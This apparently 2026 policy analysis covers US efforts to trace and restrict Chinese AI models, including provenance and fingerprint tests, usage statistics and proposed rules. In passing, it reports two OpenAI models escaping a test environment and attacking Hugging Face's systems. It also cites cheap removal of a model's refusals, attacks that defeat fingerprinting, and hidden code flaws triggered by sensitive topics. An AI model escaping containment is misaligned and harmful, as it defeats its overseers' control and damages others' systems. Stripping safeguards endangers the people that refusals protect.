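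Anysphere did not evade any restriction, because none applied to Moonshot's models and no general rule required it to name the base model. Moonshot's own licence came closest to such a rule. As quoted by a Cursor user in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, it requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the Kimi K2.5 name. Anysphere's separate partnership may have had different terms, and Moonshot made no public complaint. It is still odd that a Chinese developer's licence would require more disclosure to American customers about the origin of their software than American law does.

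The discovery depended on luck. If Cursor's traffic had used an internal code name for the model, the developer would have found nothing, and customers might have learned about Kimi only if Anysphere chose to tell them. Later versions are easier to trace once the first version's origin is public. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi K2.5.

### Testing where a model came from

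Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't work, because models learn from web pages that contain other models' answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sometimes called itself ChatGPT when it came out. Investigators have four better methods.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare weights | Both model files | A vendor that won't hand over its file; distillation into an unrelated model |
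| Compare outputs | The ability to send both models the same prompts | Very heavy retraining; deliberate changes to the answers; a product that restricts what users can ask |
| Look for a planted fingerprint | The secret prompt and access to the suspect model | A developer that planted none or won't share the secret; a host that filters prompts or answers |
| Read declared records | The vendor's cooperation, and that of its suppliers | A false, missing or outdated entry anywhere in the chain |

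A model's weights give the best evidence of whether it was derived from another model. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models have unrelated weights even if they share a design and much of their data, but a retrained copy keeps traces of its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu and colleagues used this to build a statistical test. They shuffled a model's internal units into many equivalent arrangements and checked whether the original arrangement resembled the suspected relative more than the shuffled ones did. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair.

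Someone could defeat that test by rearranging the weights file, so Zhu and colleagues designed another that matches units by how they respond to the same text. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one. Neither test detects distillation, because the new model doesn't inherit the old one's weights. Outsiders can't run either test on Composer 2 because Cursor doesn't publish its weights file.

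Comparing outputs avoids that problem. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the suspect and a possible parent thousands of short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. They record only the first token (a word or part of a word) that each model produces. The similarity score is the share of prompts on which the two match:

μ = matching answers ÷ number of prompts

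A score means little alone, because unrelated models also match sometimes. The researchers therefore also score the suspect against control models that are not its ancestors. They conclude that it is a derivative only if its match with the possible parent is significantly higher than every other match. In an invented example, the suspect matches Qwen on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and its closest control model on 1,050. The gap is about 12 times what chance variation would normally produce, so the suspect almost certainly resembles Qwen more than it resembles any of the controls.

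Making more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so the method also requires stronger evidence. With ten control models, the clearest difference must have less than a 0.5 percent probability of arising by chance. The limit then rises in steps to 5 percent for the least clear difference.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on more than 600 popular models from Hugging Face, without specifying which parent to look for. With 3,000 prompts, it found 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive results were correct. When the investigator specified one suspected parent, nearly all of the positive results were correct. This figure is more relevant to an agency that only wants to know whether a product contains DeepSeek.

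On the set of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56 to 77 percent but lowered the share of correct reports from 95 to 92 percent. A longer test picks up fainter resemblances, some of which come from similar training data rather than ancestry. The choice of control models affected the share of correct reports far more. With only four chosen at random, fewer than 10 percent of the reports on that set were correct. Two medical models, for example, look suspiciously alike if the investigator compares them only with general chatbots.

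The test would probably work less well on commercial products. The models in the experiment had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. The test also assumes that a company that starts from someone else's model will change it only lightly, since heavy changes cost almost as much as starting again. Cursor used more computing power to modify Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot had used to train it, so the test might well miss Composer 2. Many products also wrap the model in hidden instructions and don't let customers send it random text. Finally, nobody in the experiment tried to evade the test. Nikolić and colleagues say that a company that knew about it could alter its model's answers, and they leave that problem for later work.

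Planted fingerprints are meant to survive more of this. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained 11 models to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, with little effect on their other answers. Cong and colleagues found in *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) that such fingerprints could survive merging, while the weight watermarks they tested could not. But fingerprints are less reliable against a host that is actively trying to hide a model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that defeated all ten of the recent fingerprinting schemes they tested, while keeping the models useful to ordinary customers.

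A more basic drawback of fingerprints for governments is that the developer plants them and keeps the secret needed to detect them, usually to catch people who break its licence. An American agency that wanted to find Kimi models this way would need Moonshot's cooperation, and Moonshot has little reason to help remove its own models from the market.

A related technique, watermarking, can sometimes detect distillation. If a developer adds a hidden statistical pattern to its model's answers, traces of the pattern can pass to a model trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that someone with the new model's weights can detect these traces with high confidence when as little as 5 percent of the training text carried the pattern. OpenAI or Anthropic could use this to support an accusation against a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.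 It is much less useful for tracing American products distilled from DeepSeek, because anyone who runs DeepSeek's weights can generate text without a watermark.

### Screening 10,000 products

Suppose an agency buys 10,000 software products, and 500 of them contain a restricted model. Its test detects 90 percent of those 500 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,500.

| | Contains the model | Does not contain it | Total |
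|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flagged products are false alarms, even though the test is right about 95 percent of the time. Clean products outnumber those with the restricted model by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among clean products produces many false alarms. An agency that cancelled every flagged contract would wrongly punish 475 vendors and still have 50 products with the restricted model that the test missed.

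This is why the 90 to 95 percent in the Nikolić experiment can't be applied to government purchasing. Most of the models in that experiment were derivatives. If the agency tested only products it already had some reason to suspect, and 500 out of 1,000 contained the model, the same test would produce 450 correct flags and 25 false ones.

A lower error rate would also help. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of clean products, there would be 95 false alarms, and about five in six flags would be correct. The good results for a single named parent suggest that rate might be achievable, but only for vendors that aren't trying to hide anything.

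Repeating the test on the 925 flagged products would probably leave many of the same errors, because a clean model that resembles Qwen due to its training data will probably resemble it again. If the errors were independent, the second round would leave 405 correct flags and about 24 false ones. Since a flag is a reasonable basis for asking questions but a poor one for removing a product, the agency would do better to follow up with a different kind of evidence, such as the vendor's training records or a confidential comparison of the weights.

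### Who has to detect evasion

The instruments differ a good deal in what they tempt companies to do, and in who is likely to catch them.

| Instrument | Likely evasion | Who must detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule | A false declaration, or a vendor that avoids asking its suppliers | The agency and its main contractors, sometimes with help from a whistleblower |
| Official warning | Quiet use of the model, with no public mention of it | Auditors, insurers, customers and journalists |
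| Liability rule | A thinly funded subsidiary, or a host outside the country | The injured customer, after the harm |
| Entity List designation | Front companies and unlisted affiliates that buy for the developer | Exporters, banks and the Commerce Department |
| ICTS order | Mirror sites, foreign hosts and renamed derivatives | The Commerce Department, with records from hosts and download sites |

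Procurement rules have an advantage here because the agency is the customer and can make access to records a condition of the sale. A vendor that refuses can sell elsewhere. The weakness is the "reasonable inquiry" standard in the current clauses, which may leave a contractor that never asked which model its supplier uses safer than one that asked and got a vague answer.

A company may lawfully ignore a warning, so it has almost nothing to evade and is more likely to say nothing. Under liability rules, nobody checks anything until a customer has been harmed, but a court can then order the company to produce its weights, emails and training logs. Few government inspectors would have such good access. Liability comes too late to prevent the harm, however, and it doesn't work against a host with no money or no presence in the country.

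Evading an Entity List designation means evading export controls, which the Commerce Department has long experience of policing. An American who downloads the listed developer's weights isn't evading those controls. An ICTS order against the weights would be the hardest restriction to enforce. Tom's Hardware notes that copies spread through independent file-sharing networks as well as sites such as Hugging Face, and that a company can run a copy in a data centre with no outside connection. Commerce could probably still keep the model off large American hosts, which would risk too much by defying an order. The users it couldn't find would mostly be individuals, small firms, and anyone with a serious reason to hide.

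The hosted app is easier to restrict. A determined user can reach a blocked website through a virtual private network, which disguises where a connection comes from, but limits on payments and app stores discourage most people.

### Proposals for finding out what is running

The origin of models is one of the main subjects of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee released on 20 November. The committees want a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials". They would also bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

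Software companies already produce bills of materials, or lists of parts, for their code, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for AI models and training data. A useful entry for Composer 2 would name Kimi K2.5 as the base model, Moonshot as its developer, Cursor as the company that retrained it, and Fireworks as a host. If a government issued an order against Moonshot, a customer could search its records for "Moonshot" that day instead of writing to every supplier.

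The provenance standard matters because a bill of materials is useful only if its entries are accurate. Cursor's launch post presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own model, and a bill of materials that allowed the same answer would not have helped a buyer trace the model's origins. The standard would have to specify how far back a vendor must trace a model, whether merging and distillation count, and what to write when the origin is unknown. A vendor can also digitally sign a model file, which proves that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, but not what happened to it before that.

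The administration has discussed having websites disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post. Airbnb could comply because it knows that it runs Qwen, but a small hotel couldn't if its chatbot vendor had never told it which model the chatbot uses. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the Commerce Department use its ICTS powers to make model download sites require provenance documents and scan files for known signs of tampering. This would improve records close to the source, but it would also push careless or dishonest uploaders towards sites outside American control. Scanning for known tampering also doesn't reveal where a model came from.

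The main objection to requiring a bill of materials is cost. Agencies expected the supplier declarations under Section 889 to be very expensive, even though they covered equipment labeled with its maker's name. A bill of materials should be cheaper per customer, because a vendor can write it once for each version and send it to everyone. But models change more often than radios. A vendor can switch models overnight by editing a setting, and the record is then wrong until someone updates it. Small developers who built on someone else's model years ago may have no records, and a rule requiring a complete history would shut them out of federal work even if their models were harmless.

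False accusation is the other serious worry. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, because a statistical comparison of their weights gave a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model itself. The claim spread worldwide within days, and there was no agreed method for settling it. An American start-up facing a similar claim could lose its government customers long before it cleared its name. Any official test should come with published error rates, a chance for the vendor to respond, and a neutral laboratory that can compare weights confidentially.

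The committees' proposals work against each other to some extent. Accurate records depend on vendors checking their own products carefully and reporting what they find. If truthfully listing a Chinese model means losing every federal contract, vendors have a strong reason not to check, and their suppliers have a reason not to tell them. A wider waiver process, or a period in which vendors could disclose and replace a model without penalty, would probably give the government a more complete list, though it would leave some of the models in place for longer.

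## Do these measures change what companies use?

Companies hide a Chinese model only if they want to keep using it, and by most counts demand is strong. But the counts track different things, and none was designed to detect the effect of a government measure.

### Downloads and derivatives

According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees reported in November that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year on Hugging Face, the leading site for open models. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, gave the same share in August. Both figures probably come from a review that Hugging Face (2026) published in March. *China is winning the open source AI race* (daily.dev) dates the 41 percent to the year ending in February 2026 and puts the American share at 36.5 percent. If that date is right, the figure predates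 Kimi K3, the DHS order and the September advisory, so it can't show the effect of any of them.

Downloads are also a poor guide to use. A server that reinstalls the same model every night adds a download each time, while a host may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and that no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded. Very large models such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, therefore make up a very small share of downloads, although they are the kind that most worries the US government.

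Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that developers had made more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, but Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site in August, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba may have included models published elsewhere. Even the lower number is 2.6 times the total for Meta, and it grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. These figures show which models developers like to build on, but many derivatives are compressed copies or experiments that few people run.

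### Traffic and spending

Marketplaces that pass requests to many models come closer to measuring use. The largest public source is OpenRouter, which handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese. OpenRouter's data leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' own servers, so they miss Airbnb's Qwen models and probably most use by banks and government contractors. They also cover customers worldwide.

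Token counts also don't measure spending. In September, about 90 percent of the traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was text that the system had already processed and could reuse for about 0.6 cents per million tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The ranking by spending is different. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of OpenRouter customers' spending on software implementation, the largest category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1 percent. The pattern is similar at Vercel, a platform for web developers, where DeepSeek handled more than a third of the tokens while Anthropic received more than half of the money, according to AInauten's *Why the rise of open source AI isn’t hurting Anthropic … yet*.

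Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Chinese models account for 89 percent of what American companies spend on open models, with Kimi alone at 61 percent. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that the estimate rests mainly on a September survey of 400 decision-makers. Much of this money probably goes to American companies that host the models, although the article's headline describes it as paid to Chinese AI.

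It is also a large share of a small market. Menlo put the use of open models at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month, with an average price of $0.13 per million. That comes to roughly $4.5 billion a year, compared with the $122.7 billion Menlo estimates companies spend on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two figures may not cover exactly the same customers, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Open models are gaining share by volume, though, since their token use grew 22.5-fold in a year while that of closed models grew 12.1-fold.

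Other accounts suggest that many companies are still experimenting. PwC's chief AI engineer said in August that clients constantly asked about open-weight models, but "I don't see it at scale at this point" (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). German companies hardly use Chinese AI applications, according to Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), even though Germany has no general restriction on Chinese models. But a company might not count a Qwen model inside a product it bought.

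The House committees' evidence is detailed but narrow. Airbnb's Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, IANS reports, and DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The committees call the companies they examined "illustrative, not exhaustive". These cases show that large American businesses can depend on the models for everyday work, but they don't show how many do.

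### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Many articles report that 80 percent of American AI start-ups use Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, for example, attributes to partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, an estimate that nearly 80 percent of new AI start-ups use them.

The number comes from one partner at the firm, Martin Casado. In August 2025 The Economist quoted him as saying there was "an 80% chance" that entrepreneurs pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. He later clarified on social media that he meant only start-ups that use open models, which he put at 20 to 30 percent of the total. That would mean 16 to 24 percent of all start-ups use Chinese models. The figure is one investor's impression, more than a year old, of the companies that sought money from his firm.

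### Before and after the two announcements

The three agencies published their distillation advisory on 8 September, and DHS disclosed the DeepSeek order on 20 October. OpenRouter's weekly figures cover both dates. The table also draws on *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) and OpenRouter's own *LLM Rankings* page. The totals are in trillions of tokens and appear to include only the models near the top of the ranking.

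| Week | Event that week | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share of the two | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | Distillation advisory | 61.2 | 21.8 | 74% | Yicai Global |
| 5–11 October | | 86.7 | 19.0 | 82% | Chu |
| 19–25 October | DeepSeek order disclosed | 93.5 | 22.5 | 81% | Yicai Global |
| 16–22 November | House committees' report | 111.2 | 19.2 | 85% | Yicai Global |
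| Early December | | 121.6 | 21.8 | 85% | OpenRouter |

Traffic to Chinese models doubled over these three months, while traffic to American models ended where it began. DeepSeek is the only developer that the order names, yet use of its V4.1-Flash-1017 model rose from 33.6 trillion tokens in the week of the disclosure to 65 trillion four weeks later. Use of GLM-5.3-Flash, made by Z.ai, which the order doesn't name, stayed at about 12 trillion. If the order had deterred customers, DeepSeek's model should have done worse than Z.ai's. But DeepSeek had only just released its model, and a low price can easily outweigh a purchasing rule that doesn't bind most of the platform's customers.

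The weekly traffic figures are only weak evidence that the advisory or the disclosure had an effect. Traffic to American models grew by 32 percent in the week of the advisory, compared with 7.9 percent for Chinese models, and by 29 percent in the week of the disclosure, compared with 18 percent. But seven leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had upgraded their models in the first eleven days of September, which could explain the 32 percent rise. Traffic also varies widely from week to week. In early December, traffic to DeepSeek's top model fell by 28 percent in a week, and traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65 percent.

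The public data cannot show whether either announcement changed what American companies use. The Menlo survey doesn't help, because it began on the day of the advisory and ended before DHS disclosed its order. A useful study would follow only American companies for several months and compare those that sell to civilian agencies with similar ones that don't. It would also need to check which models the companies actually use, because a company under pressure may just stop mentioning a model it still uses. Some effects may not have appeared yet, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months.

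### Deterrence beyond government

Four days after DHS disclosed its order, The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that experts expected the order to influence software firms, cloud providers and other businesses. That forecast is reasonable for mid-sized vendors with federal customers, but it is not evidence that any company has switched.

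Many companies were avoiding Chinese models well before these measures. In May 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because of where they come from (quoted in Willison 2025). He included companies that understand that a model on their own servers sends nothing to its developer. Without the training data, these companies can't rule out that a model adds hidden flaws to the code it writes. If a survey found such companies avoiding DeepSeek today, readers could easily mistake a decision made in 2025 for an effect of the DHS order.

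The large hosts have responded by limiting what they promise. Microsoft once announced that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 before hosting it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article, reports that Microsoft's documentation now states that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves safety evaluation to the customer. Microsoft still offers the models, but cautious customers have less evidence of safety testing to show their auditors.

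Others doubt that companies will put warnings ahead of price. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. In August, a month after the Treasury Secretary talked about sanctions, the American software company SmartBear was testing whether to send some of its work to open-weight models. An analyst at UBS Securities told Yicai that some of the world's leading IT companies had begun to consider Chinese open models, and that the trend accelerated from May to June.

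These accounts could all be accurate, because a bank or defence supplier has much more to lose than a consumer start-up from questions about a model's origin. If they are, indirect measures may mostly reinforce the caution of companies that were already cautious.

### What a restriction would cost

By Menlo's averages, a company that uses a trillion tokens a month would pay about $130,000 for open models and $700,000 for closed ones. The difference overstates the cost of dropping a Chinese model, because companies use open and closed models for different tasks and could switch to an American open model instead, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is free on OpenRouter. But in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

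Restricting foreign open-weight models leaves defenders and researchers with less choice. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in to its systems, it used GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Two OpenAI models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test environment. Delangue later told CBS that "we couldn't have done it with an API" because of the guardrails on commercial models. He has an interest in the argument because his business hosts open models, but the example does support keeping capable open-weight models available. A comparable American open-weight model would have served just as well, and closed developers could also approve known security teams for restricted work. Neither option helps a defender who needs a model immediately. Researchers would lose out too, because they can examine and alter published weights in ways that an API doesn't allow.

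**More market power for closed developers.** Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of companies' AI spending in 2026, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to 观察者网's account of the Menlo report. Cheap open models limit what these three developers can charge for routine work. Stratechery's *Open Source* argues that the leading American labs will be fine despite Chinese competition. The spending figures support that view and weaken the argument that these labs need protection.

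China threatened unspecified retaliation over the DeepSeek order, and it could restrict rare-earth exports. State media have also argued that the United States is hurting itself. Gao and Huang (2026), in *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, warn of damage to American innovation, and Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who say the inquiry would raise costs for American companies and consumers. These outlets have an interest in making this argument, but the price figures also support it.

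### Limits that come from China

The Chinese government could reduce American use of Chinese models more effectively than anything Washington has done. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. It could do so simply by telling developers not to publish them. No American agency can intervene when developers decide whether to publish, and if the models were never published, there would be no copies to trace.

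There is little public sign that China is retreating from open models in general. Sheehan's *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* notes that many experts listened to Xi's 2026 speech for a change of policy on open models, but he repeated that China should "encourage open-source AI". Beijing could still hold back the few models it considers most sensitive. A broad export limit, however, would give up the goodwill that open models bring China. People's Daily Online's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) treats a letter from nearly 200 American start-ups opposing restrictions as a vote of confidence in Chinese open-source AI.

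Licences are already changing. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and has total annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. A small host can therefore offer the model without a separate agreement, but Amazon or Microsoft would have to negotiate one, and their customers might never see its terms. Some large hosts may decide that the model isn't worth the negotiation.

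The new terms also make American restrictions easier to apply. A host that only downloads a file has no dealings with Moonshot that the government could forbid. Once the host signs a contract and pays fees, financial sanctions would clearly prohibit the arrangement, and investigators would have records to request. Developers that want to earn money from large American customers will become more like Kaspersky, whose sales the Commerce Department could stop.

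A UBS survey that Yicai Global cites found that Chinese developers had gross margins of 20 to 40 percent and concluded that they were not paying to boost adoption. The committees' view that these developers are selling below cost can still be right, because a gross margin normally leaves out the cost of developing the next model. A developer can make money on every request and still lose money overall, which would give it a reason to raise prices later.

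### Restrict, leave alone, test or compete

The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and to build an American alternative. Their best argument is that each derivative makes a model harder to trace, so removing it becomes harder while officials wait for proof of harm. They would restrict only sensitive uses, so Airbnb could keep using Chinese models. DoorDash told the committees that it could move most of its other uses away from Chinese models almost immediately. This weakens the comparison with Huawei, because rural carriers could not replace the Huawei equipment on their radio towers that quickly.

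In a letter on 27 July, 179 AI companies asked the administration to preserve American access to open models "already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the letter never mentions China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that run open models, was more direct, telling Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used". David Sacks argues that the leading closed developers want the government to remove their open-source competition.

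The strongest point on this side is that restrictions are certain to burden American companies while attackers keep their copies. This is a good answer to fears about hacking tools but a weaker one to fears about flaws in the model itself, because those flaws endanger the company that runs it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a CrowdStrike finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive. Sacks's charge doesn't fit every closed developer, because OpenAI and Google signed the letter. Anthropic did not sign it and says it opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models, but it favours measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, and those measures would mainly affect its Chinese competitors.

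*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the government test every highly capable model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and allow only those that pass onto the American market. Chinese and American models would face the same rules. China could hardly call that unfair, because it already reviews all models, including foreign ones, before developers offer them to the public. The article would leave complaints about distillation to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. This looks doubtful for weights, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission has power over physical goods but not files sent over the internet.

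*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also calls for testing first, but because published results would make later restrictions more credible to allies and easier to defend in court. Regular government tests would cost $60 million a year. The paper would add political slant to the list of things tested, then use the ICTS rules to restrict models that fail. According to the paper, no Chinese model would come close to passing. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it protectionism to treat Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe. A test for political slant, unlike one for hijacking, would also invite a free speech challenge.

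Any such scheme has to specify whether it tests a model's bare weights or a host's finished service, including its filters. The House committees report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. Testers of the bare weights would have to assume that attackers will do this, and their test could then exclude a capable American open model as well. A test of the finished service might pass the Chinese model that the committees want to keep out. The signatories of the July letter would presumably prefer to test the service.

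An American open-weight model as good and as cheap as Kimi would give companies a reason to switch without an order, a lawsuit or a search for hidden derivatives. The House committees and Stratechery both favour this approach, though they disagree about how worrying Chinese models are. Gradient Flow blames the current gap partly on American developers' restrictive licences and smaller models, which they could change fairly quickly.

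Funding is the harder problem. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says that training a model costs far more in hardware and energy than a traditional open-source project, and asks who would pay for it without Chinese industrial policy. If the distillation claims are true, Chinese developers also saved money by relying on work that closed American labs had paid for. An American developer would need those labs' permission to do the same, or a sponsor willing to cover the full cost. Nvidia has a reason to be that sponsor, because free models help it sell chips. The government could also pay, but it would be funding a model that foreign attackers could download as easily as American companies could.
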